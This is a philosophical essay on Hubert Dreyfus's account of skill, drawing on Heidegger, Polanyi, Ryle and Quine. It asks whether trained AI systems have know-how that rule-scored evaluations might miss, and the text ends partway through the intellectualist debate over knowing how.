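# Dreyfus on skill and tools, and whether trained AI systems have know-how that tests based on rules miss

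## Skill, tools and rules: the terms of the dispute

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued for half a century that a skilled person, such as a carpenter hammering in a nail, does not consult rules. His target was symbolic AI, the dominant kind from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which programmers wrote explicit symbols and rules for a computer to apply. Many of its builders supposed that human experts also work by applying rules, even if unconsciously. On Dreyfus's account, the expert instead responds directly to the situation, without deliberating or paying attention to the tools. He called this absorbed coping. Today's AI systems learn from examples and feedback, and programmers write almost none of the rules for what the systems do. This raises the questions of whether they have the kind of skill that Dreyfus said the older programs lacked, and whether a test would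 show it if they did. Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by a few words, most of which are older than computers.

### The carpenter's hammer

Dreyfus took the example of the hammer from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that we find out what a hammer is by picking it up and hammering, not by staring at it. Heidegger used the term "readiness-to-hand" for the way we encounter equipment when we use it smoothly. The better the work goes, the less the user notices the tool. Heidegger says that a tool must "withdraw" to be ready-to-hand. A carpenter putting up a shelf thinks about the shelf and hardly at all about the hammer.

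Heidegger holds that action has its own kind of sight, so hammering is not blind or mechanical. He calls this sight circumspection, a way of finding one's bearings among things without making any of them a topic. A hammer is also ready-to-hand only in relation to nails, boards and the purpose of building something. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, relied heavily on this point against the symbolic programmers, who hoped to give computers common sense by storing millions of facts about objects, including what each object is for. Recording that a hammer is for hammering leaves out how hammers relate to nails, why anyone builds anything, and the skill of swinging a hammer.

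If the hammer's head works loose, or the hammer is too heavy for small nails, Heidegger says the carpenter discovers the trouble while hammering, not by examining the hammer and listing its properties. The tool has become unready-to-hand, a disturbance usually called breakdown. Heidegger also includes cases where a tool is missing when the carpenter reaches for it, or where an undamaged thing gets in the way of the job.

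Finally, the hammer is present-at-hand when the carpenter contemplates it as an object with properties such as length, weight and material. Heidegger illustrates the difference with the sentence "the hammer is heavy". During a job, it means that the hammer is hard to handle, while in physics it means that the object has a certain weight and presses on whatever lies beneath it. Scales can confirm the physical statement, but they can't show that the hammer is too heavy, because, as Heidegger points out, there is nothing in relation to which an object considered this way could be too heavy. Seeing the hammer as present-at-hand requires looking at it in a new way, not just putting it down.

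Retellings of Heidegger's account of tools often conflate breakdown with contemplation. In *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2018) writes that a computer becomes present-at-hand when its operating system crashes. This slightly oversimplifies Heidegger's text, in which a damaged tool briefly appears as a mere object and then becomes something to repair. Someone whose computer has crashed is therefore still at work and still knows what the machine is for. Heidegger comes closest to describing bare objects when a tool is missing, as when a carpenter without a hammer stands helplessly before nails and boards.

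### Two kinds of awareness

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described the same sort of case in different words, and writers on skill now mix the two vocabularies. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguished focal knowing, in which we attend to a thing, from subsidiary knowing, in which we rely on a thing in order to attend to something else. Cyclists attend to the ride and rely on many small muscular adjustments that they know how to make but cannot describe. For Polanyi, an object counts as a tool because somebody relies on it in this way.

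In a Gifford lecture called "Two Kinds of Awareness", which the Polanyi Society (2024) hosts, Polanyi observes that a person driving a nail attends to both nail and hammer, but in different ways. When the hammer comes down, the person feels its head hit the nail, not the handle hit the palm. The person still uses the sensations in the palm to guide the next stroke. In the 1962 paper, Polanyi explains how this comes about. Someone groping blindfolded with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against the hand. With practice, the person learns to take the jerks as knocks against objects. The feeling then changes in quality and seems to occur at the far end of the stick.

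Polanyi held that nobody can know a thing in both ways at once. A player who looks at the bat misses the ball, and the word "table" loses its meaning if you say it twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue. Skilled people can afterwards identify some of what they were relying on, but, as Walter Gulick notes in his *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, shifting attention to it breaks up what they had been attending to, so that a pianist who turns to her fingers loses the melody.

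"Focal awareness" is Polanyi's phrase, not Dreyfus's. Dreyfus speaks of transparency and, following Heidegger, of withdrawal. Both say that attention to the tool spoils the performance, though Dreyfus adds that a learner who monitors the performance may do better in the long run. They disagree about how much awareness of the tool remains when all goes well. In a 1967 passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, Dreyfus says that a blind man using his stick is aware of neither its objective traits nor the pressure in his palm, whereas Polanyi says that we remain alert to the feelings in the palm.

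Polanyi agrees that we are not aware of the pressure *in itself*, only of what it contributes to the stroke, and Dreyfus may have meant no more than that. But I doubt this reconciles everything they wrote.

Polanyi says that subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. It ranges from levels that introspection cannot reach to full consciousness, and his skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body. Dreyfus, by contrast, wrote in 2007 that when he is coping at his best and leaves a room, he does not experience the door at all and simply presses on into the possibility of going out. On Polanyi's account, he would still have subsidiary awareness of the door as something he relies on.

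Polanyi and Dreyfus also differ over rules. Gulick quotes Polanyi's remark that an apprentice who watches a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master does not know explicitly. Dreyfus would not have described the apprentice's learning that way. Neither man's description of what a carpenter notices can settle who is right, because a carpenter may act on a rule without noticing it.

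### Knowing how, and being guided by a rule

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing a fact (know-that), such as that Ithaca is in New York State, from knowing how to do something (know-how), such as play the piano. Most later writers start from this distinction. In 1946 and again in 1949, Ryle attacked intellectualism, the view that know-how is ultimately knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his plainest argument, that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever once he was told them. Ryle also argued that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. He noticed that we say people partly know how to do something, but never that they partly know a fact. A teacher can impart a truth in a moment, but a student learns a skill gradually, through practice.

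Ryle wrote, "Knowing a rule is knowing how", so the distinction between rules and skill does not match his distinction between know-that and know-how. His example is a student who accepts every premise of an argument, and the rule that takes one from premises to conclusion, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The student can recite the rule but, in Ryle's view, does not know it, because people show that they know a rule by what they do with it.

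The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked what it takes for a rule to be at work in someone's behaviour. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule truly describes it. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, though it cannot know the law. To illustrate guidance, Quine imagines two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin, the other modern and streamlined. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only those who studied it. Both also fit native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from the little grammar they learned at school.

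For Quine, a rule guides a person only if the person knows the rule and can state it. He knew that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between, rules that native speakers have implicitly in mind but cannot put into words. Quine did not call this impossible, but he asked what evidence could support it. If two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, no list of the sentences a speaker accepts will show which grammar the speaker has in mind. The evidence would have to come from other behaviour, such as which changes to a sentence or which inferences the speaker finds natural. Asking the speaker helps little, since the speaker understands the question no better than the linguist does. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, but disputes that he did.

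For machines, the interesting case is the in-between one, where a rule guides an agent that cannot state it. Quine's requirement that the agent be able to state the rule excludes this case by definition. A more useful definition is that behaviour follows a rule if the rule is represented somewhere in the agent and guides what the agent does, whether or not the agent can state it. Dreyfus needed a similar distinction. In the 1967 essay he allowed that a scientist might describe a skilled performance from outside in terms of rules, but denied that those rules need play any part in producing it. In Quine's terms, the rules might fit the carpenter's behaviour without guiding it.

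### Written rules, trained weights and tests

The rules that guide an expert system, the best-known product of symbolic AI in the 1980s, are explicit. Its builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules, each with a condition and a conclusion. A carpentry rule might be "IF the board is hardwood AND the nail goes near its end, THEN drill a pilot hole first." The program keeps a list of facts about the case and searches for rules whose conditions match. When it finds one, it adds the conclusion to the list, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. It continues until it reaches a recommendation or no more rules apply, and can then print the chain of rules it used. Dreyfus's objection to a related program, Pengi, suggests what he thought this leaves out. Pengi played a computer game with penguins and blocks of ice, and when a block came close to its player,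 it followed a rule for how to respond, such as kicking the block. Dreyfus objected that this involves no skill and no learning, since the programmers had settled in advance everything that could matter.

A neural network starts from the other end. It consists of a great many simple units that multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on. At the outset the weights are more or less random and so is the output. Training changes them. The network gets an example, say the opening of a sentence, and produces a guess at the next word; a formula called the loss, L, measures how bad the guess was; and the training program works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w changed slightly. It then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

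new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over enormous quantities of text. Developers of chatbots and AI agents usually then have the network attempt tasks, and they adjust the weights again using feedback from people or automatic checks. Programmers write the training procedure, and the computer follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes in a rule about pilot holes. If the trained network recommends one, the recommendation comes from the weights. This doesn't settle whether something in the weights should be called a rule.

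An evaluation is a test of what such a system can do or tends to do. It consists of a set of tasks, conditions for attempting them (which tools, how much time, how many tries) and a way of turning the attempts into a result. For programming tasks, evaluators often use unit tests, short programs that run the system's code and check that it returns the right answers. For essays or medical advice, they may write a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. They can also use holistic judgement, in which an expert looks at the whole piece of work and says how good it is, without having to state any criteria.

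People use the phrase "rule-based evaluation" for two things that should not be confused. It can mean scoring by criteria written in advance, such as unit tests and rubrics, which this report calls rule-scored evaluation. It can also mean checking whether the system can state or apply a rule. A test can be rule-based in one sense and not the other. An inspector with a checklist can measure a carpenter's joint for gaps and squareness, and the carpenter may pass without being able to state a single rule of joinery. A master carpenter might ask an apprentice to explain when to drill a pilot hole and judge the explanation by feel, without a checklist. Someone may also be able to state a rule but not apply it, as Ryle's student shows. Quine's schoolboys would all get the same marks on a test of which English sentences are correct, however carefully the examiners wrote the marking scheme, even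 though different rules guide the two halves of the class.

One question in the dispute is whether experts act without rules or only without noticing them. Coeckelbergh distinguishes a strong view, that experts use no rules at all when they do what they are good at, from a weaker view, that they use both rules and implicit knowledge, depending on the situation. He thinks Dreyfus held the strong view. A similar question arises for trained networks. Nobody wrote rules for them, but training may have produced rules that nobody has read. A further question is whether any test could distinguish a network from a rule-following program that did the same task equally well.

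## Dreyfus's account of how skill outgrows rules

Dreyfus thought that beginners do little except follow rules, and that they leave the rules behind as they improve. He developed this account with his brother Stuart, also a professor at Berkeley, in research for the US Air Force, and they published a first version in 1980. Hubert Dreyfus retold it for decades, usually with the examples of one adult learning to drive and another learning chess, both with an instructor. He knew that children pick up many skills by imitation or by trial and error, but he thought the changes were easier to see in an adult taking lessons. His claim that skill begins with rules is therefore about people who learn from a teacher or a manual.

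### Five stages from novice to expert

In Dreyfus's (2002) version in *Intelligence without representation*, the instructor first breaks the task into features that anyone can recognise without experience. The novice driver reads the speedometer and shifts into second gear at ten miles an hour. The novice chess player learns a fixed value for each type of piece, regardless of its position, and exchanges pieces whenever she would capture more value than she would lose. If she can't find such an exchange, she applies other rules about controlling the centre of the board. Dreyfus compares novices to computers running a program. Most novices are slow because they are trying to remember all the rules and their order of priority.

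With practice, the learner becomes what Dreyfus calls an advanced beginner, who notices things that nobody can define precisely. A driver learns to hear when an engine is racing or straining, and no description can replace hearing a few examples. A chess player learns to recognise a weakened king's side. Advanced beginners still follow rules, such as "shift down when the engine strains" or "attack a weakened king's side", but only experience can teach them to recognise when these rules apply.

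Soon the learner notices too much and has no sense of what matters. Dreyfus's competent performer copes by choosing a plan, which makes some things important and lets her ignore the rest. A competent driver on a motorway exit considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and decides that he is going too fast. He then chooses whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot or brake. A competent chess player concludes that her opponent has weakened his king's defences, decides to attack, and then ignores the weaknesses that the attack creates in her own position. Competent performers would like a rule for choosing plans, but there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list, so they have to choose without knowing whether the plan is right. If it fails, they feel responsible because they chose it themselves. Dreyfus thought that this emotional involvement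 was necessary for further progress, and that learners who stay detached stagnate. He supported this with descriptions of what learning is like, not with measurements.

The proficient performer no longer has to choose a plan. Approaching a bend in the rain, a proficient driver realises that he is going too fast, and then decides what to do about it. A chess master sees at once that she should attack, but has to calculate how. According to Dreyfus, seeing becomes automatic before acting does because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of responding to it, so people need more experience to learn the responses. Until they have it, they fall back on rules to choose the action.

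The expert no longer has to make that last decision. Her brain has divided situations that call for the same plan into smaller groups that each call for the same action, so she recognises a situation and responds to it in one step. A driver, for example, lifts her foot off the accelerator without deciding to. A grandmaster sees the move to make, and Dreyfus says she can play at five to ten seconds a move with no serious loss of quality. Psychologists have since tested that claim. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and supposes that drivers can distinguish a similar number of traffic situations.

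Dreyfus argues that an expert's ability to tell situations apart replaces the rules, and that the expert is not just using them too quickly to notice. His paper *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* gives the example of instructor pilots who taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan their instruments. The instructors had learned the same rule and believed they still used it. When Air Force psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes during simulated flights, they found that the instructors did not follow the rule. Their eye movements changed from one situation to the next and did not seem to follow any rule.

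The rule that the pilots taught did not describe or guide what they did. The psychologists found no other rule, but the pilots may have been following a more complicated one that nobody had written down. The story also raises a difficulty for Dreyfus, because much of his case rests on how skilled action feels to the person doing it, and these experts were wrong about what they were doing. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, had already objected to this kind of evidence. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he pointed out that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. Similarly, a grandmaster may be calculating without experiencing it.

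### The tennis swing and the door

Dreyfus drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how past experience makes an expert better if she no longer follows rules. When a response turns out badly, the learner comes to distinguish situations that used to look alike, and each then calls for a different response. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between a person's skills and how the world looks to her the intentional arc. In Dreyfus's example, what people learn about getting around a city shows up in how the streets look to them, and they do not consult a stored description of the city.

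Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's idea of the intentional arc to explain learning, and he borrowed another of Merleau-Ponty's ideas, maximal grip, to explain action. Maximal grip is the tendency to move towards the best available hold on a situation. For example, people looking at a painting step back and forth until they can take in both the whole and the details. They do not need to know the right distance in advance, because they can feel whether they are too close or too far away.

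Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner, or a good player on a bad day, makes an effort to watch the ball and keep the racket perpendicular to the court. When an expert is absorbed in a game, it feels more as if her arm and racket move into position by themselves, and she may not even be aware of the racket's angle. She feels tension when her position is wrong, and it eases as she moves. Dreyfus says she has no picture of the correct final position and could not form one, and can sense only whether she is getting closer to it.

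Dreyfus admitted that this sounds like magic. In the children's game of "hot and cold", the person searching gets clues from someone who knows where the object is, but in the tennis player's case nobody seems to have the equivalent knowledge. Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognise smells. On Freeman's theory, learning changes the connections between neurons so that the brain's activity tends to settle into certain patterns, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. The connections direct the activity at every point, as the slope directs the ball, so nothing in the brain has to represent the pattern where the activity will settle.

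This shows how a system could reach a goal without representing it, but Dreyfus only presumed that what Freeman found in rabbits also explains tennis. He also conceded that the valleys could count as representations in a very weak sense, since they incorporate past experience and lead to action. His opponents can therefore ask why a learned pattern that is represented in the brain and guides the swing should not count as a rule the player follows. He answers that nobody could be conscious of such a pattern or state it, but this settles the matter only if a rule has to be something a person could state.

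Dreyfus goes further when he describes leaving a room without experiencing the door. An observer could truthfully say that he used the door as a door, but Dreyfus denies that this describes his experience. He cites a 1925 lecture in which Heidegger says that we first encounter the "for going in and out" and the "for sitting", not the door or the chair. On this view, a person who is coping well feels drawn to act without being aware of any object drawing them. If that is right, the expert does not have in mind any of the objects or properties that a rule such as "if the door is closed, turn the handle" would mention. Dreyfus also liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often didn't realise he had passed the ball until a moment later.

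Dreyfus thought that watching what one is doing harms performance only in the short term. A tennis player who thinks about her grip during a lesson might play worse that afternoon and better a month later. Gehrman and Schwenkler add in their sympathetic overview, *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, that he considered conscious self-monitoring necessary when people are learning a new skill or using a familiar one in difficult conditions. An experiment that distracts players for an hour can therefore test only his claim about the short term.

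Although Dreyfus emphasized the body, he thought that some skills do not require one like ours. In the essay that describes the pilots, he says that a being with no body could master chess by playing on an imagined board. It would need only a way to perceive or imagine positions and a way to change them.

### Why more rules would not help

When a rule-based program makes a mistake, its programmers can add another rule. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) traces the hope of eventually having enough rules back to Plato. Plato held that all knowledge must be expressible in explicit definitions that anyone could apply, so he denied that cooks who work by taste and intuition know anything. Dreyfus gave several arguments that adding rules would never be enough.

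Advice about playing chess well has exceptions, unlike the rules for how a bishop may move. Martin and Williams (2025) point out in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* that the mathematician Claude Shannon noticed this in his 1950 paper on computer chess, where he wrote that such principles hold only "other things being equal". For example, a novice who always exchanges pieces to gain points will fall for an opponent who gives up valuable pieces for a better position, as Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus (2021) note in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*. A programmer could write a rule for spotting such traps, but that rule would have exceptions too, and Hubert Dreyfus thought that part of being an expert is knowing when to break the rules.

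The list of things that could matter is finite in chess but may not be outside games. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, uses the example of betting on horses. A horse's age, past performance and jockey are usually enough to go on, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checks every fact that could be relevant will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. People miss such facts too, and Dreyfus granted that a machine using only the standard facts might do better than an average handicapper. His argument therefore shows at most that an intelligent person would sometimes notice something the machine had no way to consider, not that the machine would lose more money than a person.

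A second argument is about how a program could find the relevant rule or fact. One version is the frame problem. Suppose a program keeps a description of a workshop, and someone moves the toolbox. The program must work out that the hammer inside has moved too but the colour of the walls is the same, preferably without checking every stored fact. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, proposed organising facts into "frames", which are descriptions of typical situations. A birthday-party frame would list the things that normally matter at a birthday party. But the program must first recognise that the situation is a birthday party, which requires picking out the relevant facts. If it uses another frame for that, it needs a way to select that frame, and so on. Dreyfus concluded that the problem lay in the whole approach and that adding more frames would not solve it.

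Dreyfus had found a similar regress in 1965, in programs that solved logic problems. Their designers had given them a planning method that separated essential steps from inessential ones. A program that devised the plans would need to make the same distinction, and so would any program above it. In practice, the programmer stops the regress by making the distinction by hand. The program then works, but it depends on a person's sense of what matters, the ability it was supposed to explain.

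The regress begins only if a system has to look up a rule to recognise a situation. Dreyfus thought people don't do this, because experience has already changed how the situation looks to them. If he was right about people, a machine that recognised situations without looking up rules could escape the regress too. By the 1990s he thought neural networks might offer a way to do this. The argument therefore applies to symbolic programs, not to machines in general.

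His remaining argument rests on the difference between a rule that fits behaviour and one that guides it, which he illustrated with an analogy from Merleau-Ponty. A soap bubble becomes a sphere only because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it, and the spherical shape plays no part in causing this. Similarly, "keep the racket perpendicular" might roughly describe an expert's swing without producing it. The analogy shows that this is possible, but establishing whether it is true of tennis players would take evidence about what goes on inside them.

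Dreyfus came closer to answering it for chess. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had published a transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player remarks that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Simon believed that such players search through possibilities the whole time, guided by rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked how the player had found the rook. If he had found it by a fast and accurate unconscious search, why did he then switch to a slow conscious one? If the unconscious search was inadequate, what did he gain by doing the same thing consciously? Dreyfus concluded that players "zero in" on a promising area by a different process, and only then "count out" the moves. This is a good argument against the idea that players use only one kind of search, but an unconscious set of rules might still be good at suggesting moves that the player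 needs conscious search to check.

### What Dreyfus said about computer chess

Many people remember Dreyfus mainly for saying that computers would never play good chess and then losing to one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told this story on the BBC in 2017. Martin and Williams checked it against the record and found it partly true.

In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the 1965 report, Dreyfus noted that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Journalists later misreported this as a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus himself did lose to a program in 1967, MacHack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert enjoyed this, but he also fairly complained that Dreyfus discussed chess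 programs as if nothing had happened since the child's victory.

In 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus said on television that he had always thought computers could play championship chess in principle. The report supports him. He argued in it that a machine using rules of thumb to narrow its search will always lose some games that people could win, but added that for chess this was "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle work through every possibility. His defence in 1997 left out that he had been much more pessimistic about chess in practice. He had listed it among the "uncomputable games", suggested that programs might be near their limit, and called one common approach to such games "doomed to failure".

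To explain why he called chess uncomputable, Martin and Williams compare it with nim, which he listed as computable. In nim, two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take as many as she likes, but only from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer could win by examining every possible sequence of moves, but there is also a shortcut. The number of matches in each row can be written as a sum of fours, twos and ones. For rows of three, four and five matches, this gives:

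| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 matches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The winning strategy is to make every total even. Here the total for the twos is odd, so the player takes two matches from the row of three, leaving rows of one, four and five. Any move by her opponent changes exactly one row, which makes at least one total odd, and she can always make every total even again. Her opponent can never take the last match, because that would leave every total at zero, which is even. Nimrod, a machine that played nim at the Festival of Britain in 1951, used this method and did not look ahead.

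Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning about chess as a process of elimination. A computer could solve chess only by working through every possible game or by using a shortcut like the one for nim. Shannon estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games, far too many to work through, and nobody has found a shortcut. Shannon also proposed a compromise in which the program would use rules of thumb to pick promising moves and look further ahead only along those. Dreyfus expected this to fail because he believed that good players' sense of which moves are promising does not consist of rules and that nobody could extract rules from it.

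Deep Blue combined selective search with explicit formulas for evaluating positions. It also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, which, according to Martin and Williams, neither Shannon nor Dreyfus had foreseen. When a position from one of these games came up again, Deep Blue weighed how often each move had been played, how strong the players were and who had won. It could therefore draw on experts' judgement without anyone having to turn that judgement into general rules. This is a gap in Dreyfus's argument, but probably not the main one. Stored games help only while the position matches one of them, and after that Deep Blue had to rely on the kind of search that Dreyfus had dismissed. It also only had to play better than Kasparov, which it could do without solving chess, even if every step of the argument about solving chess was correct.

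Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov doesn't show how Kasparov played. Dreyfus's report made one claim about what computers could do and another about how people play, and the victory counts against only the claim about computers. He even suggested in 1965 that a player who zeroed in on the important area and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

### How the skill model has changed

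The list of stages has varied. According to the web page *Skill Acquisition Models*, the 1980 original had a final stage called mastery and no advanced beginners. Later versions, including Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), added the advanced beginner and dropped mastery. In 2021, Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse restored mastery as a sixth stage. On their account, masters are experts who are dissatisfied with what normally works and will risk performing worse for a time to find something better. Their example is Dick Fosbury, who realised that the new foam landing mats let high jumpers go over the bar backwards and land on their shoulders.

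The more important change concerns deliberation. Several critics had objected that experts deliberate all the time. Rousse and Dreyfus reply that the brothers only ever claimed that experts act without making decisions "when things are proceeding normally". This is partly fair, because Hubert Dreyfus had written in the 1990s that an expert who meets something new will at best fall back to competence. But the 2021 version has much more detail on what happens in such cases. An American driver in England, for example, has to keep reminding herself which way the traffic flows, much as a learner would. Rousse and Dreyfus call this calculative deliberation and regard it as a temporary step down to an earlier stage.

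They also describe changes of plan that involve no deliberation. A baseball outfielder runs to catch a ball, sees that it will go over his head, and immediately takes account of the wall and the runners. Experience has taught him to see both situations, and he switches between them without deciding to.

Rousse and Dreyfus's largest concession is that experts sometimes deliberate without losing their grasp of the situation, which they call perspectival deliberation. An expert may see a situation in two ways and imagine where each would lead, or may feel uneasy about her first impression and look again at details she had ignored. They illustrate this with the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading his crew uphill through tall grass, with the flames close behind, when he stopped, set fire to the grass in front of them and told the men to lie down in the ashes.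 Dodge survived, but the men thought he had lost his mind and ran on, and thirteen of them died. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that the grass, which had been an obstacle, suddenly looked to Dodge like a means of escape. That may be so, but they also credit his knowledge of how fires behave, so the story fits equally well with the view that experts reason from such knowledge.

The revised model is more believable than the slogan that experts don't think, but it is also harder to refute. If "normal" meant any situation in which experts do not deliberate, the claim would be true by definition. Rousse and Dreyfus mostly avoid this by tying normality to what the expert has encountered before. The model therefore implies that an expert has to calculate more when a situation is less like her past experience, and researchers could test this.

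The most recent restatement of the model, Rousse and Scapini's *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026), applies it to people who work with AI. They observe that novices can now produce expert-level work without going through the stages, and that many professionals supervise work they could not do themselves. They argue that a new kind of expertise is developing, which they call orchestration. People first discover what AI can do, then learn how far to trust it and when to rely on their own judgement, and finally redesign their work around it. They support this with an extended example about an accountant and anecdotes from consulting, so it is more a proposal than a finding.

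Rousse and Scapini distinguish intuition, which experts rely on in familiar situations, from judgement, a more reflective ability to see what is worth doing and why. Teachers can put some of their judgement into words, but never all of it. A person who checks an AI system's work needs judgement more than the absorbed coping that Hubert Dreyfus described. Rousse and Scapini still think that judgement grows out of years of hands-on experience, and they worry that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to gain it.

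## The case that skilled action is guided by knowledge and thought

Dreyfus made separate claims about what absorbed coping is like and what produces it. He described an expert whose work is going well as not noticing herself deliberating or consulting rules. To explain the action, he claimed that skilful coping "does not require a mental representation of its goal at all", a statement White quotes in *Hubert Dreyfus*. A critic can accept the description and reject the explanation, because something may guide what we do without our noticing it. Intellectualists, who hold that know-how is knowledge of facts, can argue this way. John McDowell, who debated Dreyfus in print, holds that reason operates in skilled action even when nobody is deliberating. Barbara Montero and Wayne Christensen, among others, think that Dreyfus's description is wrong too.

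### Ryle's regress and the replies

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) attacks the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth about how to do it. Ryle argued that people can also consider truths well or badly. A chess player may think of a useless maxim, or of a good one when it no longer applies. If considering one truth well required first considering another, and so on, nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it and nobody has any to lend.

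The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument with premises like these:

1. If you do something, you use your knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact. (This is intellectualism.)
3. To use your knowledge of a fact, you must contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself doing something.

To hammer in a nail, then, a carpenter must contemplate a fact about hammering. Contemplating is also an action, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of another fact, which she must contemplate too, and this repeats without end, so she can never hammer in the nail. Since carpenters do hammer in nails, at least one premise is false.

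Ryle rejected premise 2, but the philosopher Carl Ginet rejected premise 3 instead. Ginet wrote in 1975 that when he leaves a room, he shows that he knows the door will open if he turns the knob and pushes, and he does it "quite automatically", without formulating that fact even in his head. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whose 2001 paper revived intellectualism, adopted this reply and also restricted premise 1 to things people do intentionally, because it is plausible only for those. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light may contemplate the fact that the light is red, but she does not do so intentionally, so premise 1 does not apply to that thought and the regress stops.

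This refutes the argument as numbered, but it is less clear whether it refutes Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that he was attacking the idea that intelligent action must be accompanied by acts of considering truths, and that intellectualists who drop this requirement have conceded that point to him.

They also have to explain what brings the relevant fact to bear on this nail and this board if the carpenter does not pick it out by thinking of it. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) describes one answer, which is that automatic mechanisms do this and are not themselves intelligent. But Ryle's stupid chess player could recite every maxim that the clever one had taught him, and still lacked a sense of which maxim to apply and when. If a mechanism supplies that sense, a good part of the difference between the players lies in the mechanism and not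 in what they know.

Ryle's defenders have tried to rebuild the regress argument without premise 3. One version replaces contemplating a fact with using it, on the grounds that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Stanley answers that using know-how would then also require knowing how to use it, so Ryle's own view would face the same regress.

Brian Weatherson's 2017 version of the regress argument is harder to dismiss. It applies to any intelligent performance, whether or not it is intentional. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot before reversing does something intelligent, though she did not decide to remember. Thinking of the right maxim at the right moment seems intelligent in the same way. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and all know-how is knowledge of facts, then using one fact requires knowing another, and so on.

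An intellectualist can reply that the driver's check is evidence of her knowledge without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. That stops the regress, but it is hard to reconcile with Stanley and Williamson's later claim that knowledge guides every skilled action. They could deny that remembering is an action, but then much of what makes a driver good would not be part of her skill.

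Ryle and Dreyfus disagreed about whether experts still use rules. Both thought that explicit rules are for learners, and Ryle called them "banisters for toddlers". But Ryle also wrote that a good chess player observes rules without thinking of them, and he compared rules to spectacles, which people look through and not at. Dreyfus thought that experts no longer follow rules, even unconsciously. In a 2005 address, which *Battle of Myths* (2019) discusses, he said that supposing a beginner's rules become unconscious is like supposing that a cyclist's training wheels become invisible, when in fact the cyclist has taken them off.

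### Swimming, and knowing a fact in a practical way

Stanley and Williamson also gave their own account of knowing how. In English we say that Mary knows how to play the piano much as we say that she knows where to find an Italian newspaper, and knowing where to find one is knowing an answer to a question. By analogy, someone knows how to do something if, for some way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to do it. Critics point out that not all languages follow the English pattern; Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, *umet'*, which never takes a question or a that-clause. But the account has a more basic problem.

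Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right and the pupil believes her. The pupil now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim, but she would still drown if she fell in.

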